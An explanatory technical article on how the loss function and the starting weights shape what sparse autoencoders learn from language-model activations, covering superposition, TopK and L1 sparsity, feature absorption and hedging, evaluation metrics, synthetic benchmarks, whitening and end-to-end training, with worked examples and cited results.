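# How the reconstruction loss and the starting weights shape what a sparse autoencoder learns

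## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its output is judged

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity, a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, so that the sum can be read as a short list of concepts. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs.

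An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input. It maps a vector to a sparse code, then maps the code back to a vector. The simplest loss (the number that training pushes down) is the squared difference between the original vector and the reconstruction, which doesn't measure whether the directions in the SAE's dictionary are meaningful. Training also has to start from some dictionary, and one built from a sample of real activity may end up quite different from one that began as random numbers. The loss and the starting weights therefore both affect whether the learned directions fit the names people give them.

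### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are called *activations*, and an SAE trains on them. In many layers, each coordinate of the vector is called a neuron. Neurons in language models seem to rarely stand for just one thing, which makes the network harder to read. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*.

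*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explored an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. The paper treats a *feature*, roughly a property of the input that the network uses, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other somewhat. When one is present, others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two features that rarely occur together rarely disturb each other.

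In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a small network had to pass five features through two dimensions. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Still, the hypothesis readily accounts for polysemantic neurons. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the architecture sets the coordinate axes and training sets the feature directions, so a single axis can partly align with several features.

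*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why sparsity also matters for getting the features back out. It stores three colours as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, made of one third red only, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, so the two can't be told apart from their position in the plane. But if at most two of red, green and blue can be present at once, each point corresponds to exactly one mixture. An SAE relies on the same restriction in a much harder setting, where the directions are unknown.

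### The encoder and the decoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic SAE as two equations, here with σ for the rule that makes most values zero:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here x is an activation with d numbers, and z has n numbers, where n is usually many times d. Each entry of z belongs to one hidden unit, or *latent*. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output. Each decoder direction is called an *atom*, and together they form the dictionary. The bias b_pre shifts the data towards zero before encoding and shifts the copy back afterwards, while b_enc makes each latent more or less likely to fire. In the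 simplest case σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the language model supposedly represents. The distinction is worth keeping because a latent may not correspond to a feature.

One pass can be worked by hand with two dimensions and three latents. Let the atoms be the red, green and blue directions above, let each encoder direction equal its atom, and set b_enc to zero and b_pre to (2, 1). Suppose the input contains red and green, each at strength 1, on top of that offset:

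x = (2, 1) + (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866) = (2.5, 1.866)

Subtracting b_pre leaves (0.5, 0.866). The dot products of this vector with the three encoder directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU turns them into z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder adds half of red to half of green, which gives (0.25, 0.433), and then restores the offset:

x̂ = (2.25, 1.433), with squared error 0.25² + 0.433² = 0.25

The right two latents fire, but at half their proper strength, because the red and green directions partly cancel each other. Doubling the encoder's output would make this copy exact, but an input with red alone would then come out twice as strong as it should be. So with these encoder directions and a zero encoder bias, some error remains even when the dictionary is perfect, and the error alone isn't enough to tell whether the dictionary or the encoder caused it.

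### Two routes to sparsity

A sparse autoencoder needs a constraint that keeps its code sparse, because without one it can copy its input trivially. With 2d latents, for example, the atoms could be the coordinate axes and their negatives, and a ReLU encoder would reproduce every activation exactly while revealing nothing new.

The older route adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

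The second term is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values, weighted by λ. This penalty pushes small values to zero, as intended, but it also shrinks large ones. Suppose an activation lies exactly along one atom and has length a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the reconstruction is too short even though the atom points in exactly the right direction. Gao and colleagues found this effect in trained SAEs by freezing the dictionary and re-optimising the strengths of the latents that had fired. The strengths tended to rise in L1-trained SAEs, but not in SAEs that used a hard rule to decide which latents fire.

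That hard rule is TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values for each input and sets the rest to zero. Because k sets the number of firing latents directly, the main loss can be squared error alone. In practice, Gao and colleagues add a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe TopK SAEs with a single-layer encoder and decoder as a common architecture in recent work.

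Two related methods come up often. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs, so inputs use k latents on average, but any one input may use more or fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. McDougall and colleagues train it with a direct penalty on the number of latents that fire.

### From toy data to released suites

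Sparse coding is decades older than language models, but its present use in interpretability owes much to an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, built each data point from about five of them, and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the result. The atoms came to match the true directions closely when the penalty's weight was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, even though the loss contained no information about those directions. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed its inputs well but missed the true directions, so low error did not guarantee the right dictionary even on simple synthetic data. The results were much less clear on activations from a small language model, and the three presented their findings as preliminary.

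Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In the same year Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2026 the team behind the Qwen language models released a much larger set, *Qwen-Scope*, with SAEs for every layer of seven models. Each SAE has roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents and a k of 50 or 100.

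### What has to be set before training

Gradient descent adjusts existing weights, so an SAE needs starting values for its atoms, its encoder directions, and the biases b_pre and b_enc. It also needs a starting scale, which is the length of the encoder directions and determines how large the first reconstructions are. A JumpReLU SAE needs starting thresholds as well.

"Random initialisation" usually refers to the atoms. McDougall and colleagues draw each atom's entries from a zero-centred uniform distribution and rescale the atom to length 1. They copy the encoder directions from the atoms, let the two diverge during training, set both biases to zero and start every threshold at 0.001. Gao and colleagues also choose random directions and copy them into the encoder, but they set b_pre to the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample.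 Even this standard "random" start therefore takes b_pre from the data. *Data-driven initialisation* in the fuller sense takes more of the starting values from the data, above all the atoms.

In tests on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, Gao and colleagues found that copying the atoms into the encoder substantially lowered the reconstruction error. Choosing the scale so that the first reconstructions matched the inputs in length had no additional effect when combined with this copying, and was slightly harmful when used alone.

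The copied encoder also helped reduce the number of *dead latents*, which never fire. These latents add nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss gives them no gradient to improve. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead when it has not fired for 10 million tokens. They saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents that used a copied encoder and their auxiliary loss. The starting weights are one of several causes of dead latents, and off-centre data is another. A low dead count shows that the SAE uses its capacity, but a latent can fire often without meaning anything.

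### The yardsticks

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers judge an SAE by indirect measures, each of a different property.

*Explained variance* is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the mean activation x̄ scores 0. Some papers report the fraction itself, as normalised error or unexplained variance. The score should be read alongside *L0*, the average number of latents that fire on one input, because a larger L0 or a larger dictionary makes copying easier. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for released SAEs on layer 6 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. One with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 38 left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and one with about 64,000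 latents and an L0 of 118 left 12.1%. The second SAE copies the activations more accurately, but these figures don't establish that its dictionary is better.

Neither explained variance nor L0 depends on what the atoms mean. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give every possible activation its own atom and copy perfectly without finding any structure. L0 is also an average, so it can be low even when some latents fire on a large share of tokens. Explained variance doesn't reflect how much each error affects the language model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a higher L0 barely changed explained variance in their SAEs but generally brought the language model closer to its normal performance when it ran on the copies.

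*Mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS) compares the dictionary with the truth directly. For G true features f_g and atoms d_j it is

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, f_g)$$

An MMCS of 1 means that every true feature has an atom pointing in exactly the same direction. Random atoms would also score above zero. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 32,768 random atoms would have a cosine of about 0.15 with any given feature. MMCS is unaffected by surplus or duplicate atoms, and it doesn't measure whether the encoder fires at the right moments. Its main limitation is that it requires known features, which in practice means synthetic data. For real models, researchers can only compare one learned dictionary with another, which measures agreement. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did this with dictionaries of different sizes and never got an MMCS above roughly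 0.4.

The *automated interpretability score* measures how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. In the version used in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which texts in a new mix make the latent fire. The score is the share of correct predictions. It doesn't show whether the model under study uses the latent's direction. A description can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score. Another concern is how the method scores dictionaries that have not been properly trained.

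*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents can detect a concept chosen in advance, such as positive sentiment. Karvonen and colleagues pick the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent is nearly enough to detect the concept. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on 61 classification tasks. Probing misses concepts that nobody thought to test, and a latent that separates the examples may be responding to something that often appears with the concept rather than to the concept itself.

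Only *causal editing* intervenes in the language model. A researcher changes a latent's value, or adds a multiple of its atom to the activation, and observes the output. In *Qwen-Scope*, a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and suppressing one strongly active latent removed the Chinese. RAVEL, a stricter test that Karvonen and colleagues include in their benchmark, also checks for side effects. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language. A successful edit shows that the direction influences behaviour, but the latent may not fire every time the concept is present, and a handful of successes is little evidence about the other tens of thousands of latents.

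Two measures of quality can rank the same SAEs differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by automated interpretability and by how well their latents steered the model's output. The rank correlation was 0.298, meaning that the two rankings put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

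## What squared reconstruction error rewards

Every feature that an SAE fails to reproduce adds to its squared error. The amount added depends on how often the feature occurs and how strong it is, not on whether anyone could name it.

### The price of a missing feature

Write an activation as a sum of features,

$$x = \sum_i b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

where f_i is a direction of length 1, b_i is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, and c_i is its strength. Suppose an SAE reproduces everything except feature i. Its squared error is zero on inputs without the feature and c_i² on inputs with it, so the average error is

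$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

where p_i is the probability that the feature is present. A feature that occurs a quarter as often as another but is twice as strong costs the same to leave out.

The formula is approximate. When features overlap, other atoms can reproduce part of a missing one. The output bias can also supply a feature's average contribution, which lowers the error from omitting the feature by p_i² times the squared mean strength. This correction is negligible for rare features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports this bias effect in an SAE with a single latent and two independent features. The latent matched the first feature, and the bias took on the direction of the second at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's firing probability.

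Feature frequencies in real networks seem to have a long tail. To imitate this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew firing probabilities evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−1.2 (about one input in 16) to 10^−5.5 (about one in 316,000). If all features are equally strong, the most common one contributes about 20,000 times as much variance as the rarest, and an SAE could ignore the rarer half of the features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

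### Absorption

Even when the error is zero, the dictionary may be wrong. Suppose two features A and B have orthogonal unit directions, and A is present whenever B is. For example, A could be "starts with S" and B could be "is the word *short*". The inputs are then A alone or A + B. A dictionary with atoms A and B and one with atoms A and (A + B)/√2 both reconstruct these inputs perfectly, but the first needs two latents for A + B, while the second needs only one for either input.

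Any pressure towards sparsity favours the second dictionary. Under an L1 penalty, the latents for A + B sum to 2 with the first pair of atoms and to √2 with the second. Under TopK with k = 1, the squared error alone favours the second pair, because the first leaves an error of 1 on every A + B input and the second leaves none. With a larger k, the second pair uses one fewer latent for A + B, so another latent can reproduce some other feature.

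*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this *feature absorption*. The latent for A seems to track A but doesn't fire when B is present, because the latent for B has absorbed A's direction. In the paper's toy model of four features, an SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. When B occurred without A in 5% of cases, partial absorption still occurred, and the latent for A fired alongside B at about two thirds of its normal strength.

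The team then looked for absorption in language models, using the first letter of a word as the feature because the correct answer is always known. In one released SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Another latent, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a classifier trained on labelled data, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting this latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect.

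Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of released ones, and found more of it in SAEs with wider dictionaries or a lower L0. Their rate is probably an underestimate, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely silent and a single other latent dominates. But all the evidence comes from spelling, where a word always implies its first letter, and we don't yet know how common absorption is when concepts are more loosely related.

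### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the dictionary has room for only one of these latents, squared error produces a different distortion, which *Feature Hedging* named hedging.

With the same A and B, suppose B is present in a fifth of the inputs that contain A, and a single latent uses the same direction d for encoding and decoding, so that it turns x into (d · x)d. If d equals A, the error is 0 on A alone and 1 on A + B, for an average of 0.2. Tilting d towards B until its B component is 0.236 times its A component raises the error on A alone a little, lowers the error on A + B by more, and brings the average to its minimum of about 0.153. The latent that minimises the error therefore mixes A and B. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on such data, the B component was about a quarter of the A component.

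A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent took on a negative amount of B, and the penalty didn't help there either. The penalty could prevent hedging only when B was somewhat more common alongside A but also occurred without A.

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared how far the old atoms moved along the new atoms' directions with how far they moved along random directions. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the continued training should remove that part. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the measured hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on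 stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

Changing the dictionary size can't remove both problems, since wider dictionaries have more absorption and narrower ones have more hedging. Several proposed remedies change the loss instead.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong features if too few latents may fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model of 50 features with orthogonal directions and correlated activations, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. When the L0 was 5, every latent mixed correlated features. The mixing lowered the error. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Comparing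 error at equal L0, the usual way to rank SAEs, would therefore have ranked the true dictionary below the mixed one. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, though many of the others were still correct.

Starting an SAE at the true dictionary doesn't prevent this. In a smaller model with two active features on average, the researchers did so with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that when L0 is too low the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error, so some small change to it lowers the error. The wrong latents can persist after L0 is corrected. SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to the correct 11 kept many wrong latents, while those that came down from 20 recovered the features.

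Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between atoms, which in their toy models was smallest at the correct L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked near the same L0. Many released SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this estimate.

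The estimate is rough, however. Some of the overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range. The first-letter study found its cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE, so there may be no single correct value.

### Shrinkage

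An L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks a latent's value from a to a − λ/2, and it also changes which features are worth representing. Without the penalty, a latent for a feature of strength a lowers the loss by a² whenever the feature is present. With the penalty, it lowers the loss by only (a − λ/2)², or not at all if a is below λ/2. This reduces the benefit of representing weak features proportionally more than strong ones. For example, a latent for a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss 9% as much as one for an equally common feature of strength 1 without the penalty, but less than 2% as much with λ = 0.4.

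TopK avoids shrinkage but keeps the bias towards frequent features, and absorption and hedging both occur in SAEs of the TopK family.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs well also learns the right features when its settings match the data. Their toy model had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each input. That is 32 times as many features as dimensions, while earlier toy models mostly had about twice as many. Each feature occurred independently of the others, and all strengths came from the same distribution.

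The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A Matryoshka SAE's loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested parts of its dictionary, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the input on their own.

In the first version of the test, every feature had the same probability, 0.00625. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

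TopK's success means that the data contained enough information to find the features, and that an SAE trained on squared error could find them. BatchTopK also uses squared error, and differs mainly in limiting the total number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions. This is plausible but untested, and the result is odd in that the number of features present varied from input to input, which BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can accommodate.

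The second version used the long-tailed probabilities described above. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, although Matryoshka recovered some moderately frequent features and missed some of the most common ones.

The formula fits this pattern well. The most common 9% of features account for roughly 60% of the variance, so SAEs that explained 71% must also have partly reproduced features that had no matching atom. The rarest 57% of features, roughly the share that TopK missed, account for little more than 1% of the variance.

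Real features are surely not independent. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that correlations would only make recovery harder, which agrees with the work on absorption and hedging. But their own results give a reason not to rely on TopK's lead. On activations from a language model, TopK and the other types did little better than versions of themselves with partly frozen random weights, and the researchers call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified data.

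### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a more realistic dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average 34 features are active, and their firing probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a feature can occur only when its parent does, and never with its siblings. Weaker correlations link features across the whole set.

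They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, and used F1 to score each latent as a detector of its closest feature. F1 is high only if a detector raises few false alarms and misses few cases. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Simple classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974, so the activations held information that the SAEs did not isolate.

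Matching pursuit SAEs choose one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance and matched the features even less well. Their more flexible encoder apparently lowered the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

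Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same dataset and measured recovery with MMCS:

| SAE type | Explained variance, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | MMCS, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

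TopK leads again, so its advantage doesn't depend on independent features. But Matryoshka comes last here and first in the benchmark's own results, both on F1 and on a comparison of directions, for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each atom with a different true feature and averaged the cosines. Their average covers only as many features as the SAE has latents, while MMCS covers all of them, but it is unclear whether this explains the reversal. Their comparison also left out plain TopK, and neither k = 20 nor k = 100 matches the true average of 34. In both sets of results, explained variance is a poor guide to recovery, but it remains unclear which type of SAE recovers features best.

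The dataset also can't reproduce everything that matters in a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so those settings are guesses. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, reasoning that an SAE that fails on data made of sparse linear features is unlikely to work on a real model.

### The shape of a concept

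All of these synthetic datasets represent a feature as a single straight direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each sparsity rule brings further assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. In its analysis, a latent stands for one concept only if the region where it fires includes the activations that contain the concept and excludes the rest.

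A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a fixed value. The boundary between inputs that activate the latent and inputs that don't is therefore flat, so using these SAEs assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. But some concepts may depend on magnitude, for example by occupying a middle range of lengths along one direction, which a single flat boundary can't isolate.

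Under TopK, a latent fires when its value is among the k largest. If we ignore biases, doubling an activation doubles every latent's value and keeps their order, so the same latents fire. The regions where latents fire are therefore pyramids with their tips at the origin, and TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also gives every input the same number of latents, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. Researchers have found that some language models place the days of the week around a circle in a plane, while the truth of a statement seems to need only one direction. ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK can use more latents for the days of the week than for truth.

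Squared error also doesn't determine how an SAE's atoms line up with a curved concept, such as the circle of weekdays. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes between atoms that act as directions, which together span the space around a concept, and atoms that act as points, which mark positions on it. Ordinary SAEs use directions. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on a circle using at most two latents at a time, and they can do so equally well after any rotation, so the reconstruction error doesn't require any of them to point at Monday.

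## Other measures of error and added loss terms

Squared error depends only on the size of a deviation, not on its direction or its effect on the language model. Some alternatives weight directions differently or measure the error in the model's predictions. Others keep squared error and add a term that penalizes one particular fault.

### Whitening

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Let u_1, …, u_d be the principal components of the activations, which are directions at right angles along which the activations are uncorrelated, and let v_i be the variance along u_i. *Whitening* subtracts the mean and divides each of these coordinates by its standard deviation:

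$$y_i = \frac{u_i\cdot(x-\bar x)}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

Every coordinate of y then has variance 1. If an SAE turns y into ŷ, and undoing the whitening turns ŷ into x̂, the mean cancels from the difference:

$$\|y-\hat y\|_2^2 = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)^2}{v_i}$$

Squared error on whitened activations sums the squared error in each direction, divided by the variance of the activations in that direction. Plain squared error is the same sum without the division.

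Suppose there are two directions, with variances 100 and 1. An SAE that reproduces the first and omits the second has a plain squared error of 1 out of 101, so it explains 99% of the variance. Getting the strength of the first direction wrong by 10% adds as much error as omitting the second, because 0.1² × 100 = 1. After whitening, both directions have variance 1, so omitting either adds an error of 1, while the 10% mistake adds only 0.01. Whitening helps if the second direction carries a feature, but if it carries only noise, the SAE will use latents to reproduce that noise.

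Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained every SAE with and without whitening and scored the results on SAEBench:

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
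| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last two rows measure disentanglement, the degree to which different concepts have different latents. Both tests delete the 20 latents most closely tied to a concept. In spurious correlation removal, the deletion should, for example, stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender. In targeted probe perturbation, it should make the classifier for that concept less accurate without affecting the classifiers for other concepts.

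Whitening raised probing accuracy by about five percentage points for both types of SAE and lowered explained variance by about four points. Disentanglement improved only for ReLU SAEs, and the changes for TopK SAEs were not statistically significant. The reported 372% gain in targeted probe perturbation mostly reflects a very low starting score. Even with whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below TopK SAEs without whitening on both disentanglement measures.

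It is also unclear whether a different measure of error produced these gains. According to the paper's description of training, the SAE undoes the whitening before computing the loss, so the loss is plain squared error again. Whitening would then change only the encoder's input, the sparsity penalty, the course of training and the starting dictionary, although the paper also describes it as giving all directions equal importance. The starting dictionary would change because a random atom in whitened space, converted back to the original scale, leans towards the directions in which the activations vary most.

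*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested whitening in an extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, where a few very large values put 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Ordinary SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left about a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Whitening lowered the error outside that direction by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening lowered the outside error by less than 2%, and in Gemma-2-2B it raised it slightly. The total error rose in all three of these models.

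The gain in Qwen probably came mostly from turning down the dominant direction, not from equalising variances. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, the researchers added a constant to every variance, equal to a ten-thousandth of the largest one. At most a dozen or so of the other 3,583 directions could have a variance above that constant, so the procedure did little to equalise them. A simpler method, which removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the output, lowered the outside error by 38% and also reduced the total error.

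### Errors in the network's predictions

Neither plain nor whitened error depends on what the language model does with a direction. In 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed training on the model's output instead. Their method puts the SAE's copy in place of the original activation, runs the remaining layers with the model's weights frozen, and compares the new predictions p̂ with the original predictions p:

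$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

On GPT-2 small, these *end-to-end* SAEs did less than 45% as much damage to next-word prediction as ordinary L1-trained SAEs with the same L0. An end-to-end SAE with an average of 27.5 active latents did about as much damage as an ordinary one with 69.4. But the end-to-end SAEs changed the activations in later layers much more, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. The learned atoms were also not robust across random seeds. Adding the squared error at the later layers to the loss brought the activations there much closer to the originals and kept most of the gain in sparsity. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as usual.

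Most of the benefit turned out to be available more cheaply. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and used a combined loss for the last 25 million:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

The weight α changes with every batch so that both terms have the same size. This short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the extra next-word loss that the SAE's reconstructions cause. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time, but did worse at k = 20. Restricting the fine-tune to a simple, rank-2 change in the SAE's weights still gave more than half of the gain. This suggests that much of the damage to predictions comes from a simple error in an otherwise usable dictionary.

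The effect on interpretability was mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and on RAVEL, the test of side effects, but got worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and they got worse on RAVEL but better at removing spurious correlations. SAEs with full end-to-end training predicted the next word about as well as the fine-tuned ones but scored clearly lower on RAVEL, absorption and both disentanglement measures. Karvonen suspects this is partly because end-to-end training has to process whole passages and so can't shuffle the tokens. Larger batches should reduce this problem, but they made little difference to the fine-tuned SAEs.

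### Preserving what a linear classifier can read

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, starts from a common use of activations, which is to fit a linear model that reads some property from them. The "decoder" in the title is this linear readout, not the decoder of the SAE. For a batch of n activations, stacked as the rows of X, the matrix

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top$$

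turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best linear readout, where ρ is a penalty on large weights. The new loss combines the usual reconstruction error with the disagreement between readouts fitted to the originals and readouts fitted to the copies:

$$\gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X-K_{\hat X})\,Y\|^2}{\|K_X Y\|^2}$$

Y holds random targets, so the method needs no labelled concepts.

A simplified case shows how this differs from whitening. If the only constraint is how many dimensions the copy may use, leaving out a direction of variance v adds (v/(v + ρ))² to the disagreement. With ρ = 1, directions with variances 100 and 1 add 0.98 and 0.25, a ratio of about 4 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 under plain squared error. Leaving out a direction of faint noise with variance 0.01 adds only about 0.0001, whereas with whitening it would add as much as any other direction.

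Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, with the new term added to the loss for one SAE in each pair. The term lowered readout disagreement by 10.6 to 11.4% on new data without worsening reconstruction, but made each SAE training step about 21% slower. Replacing it with a whitened-error term increased the disagreement by about 12%, though Deshpande did not match the reconstruction error in that comparison.

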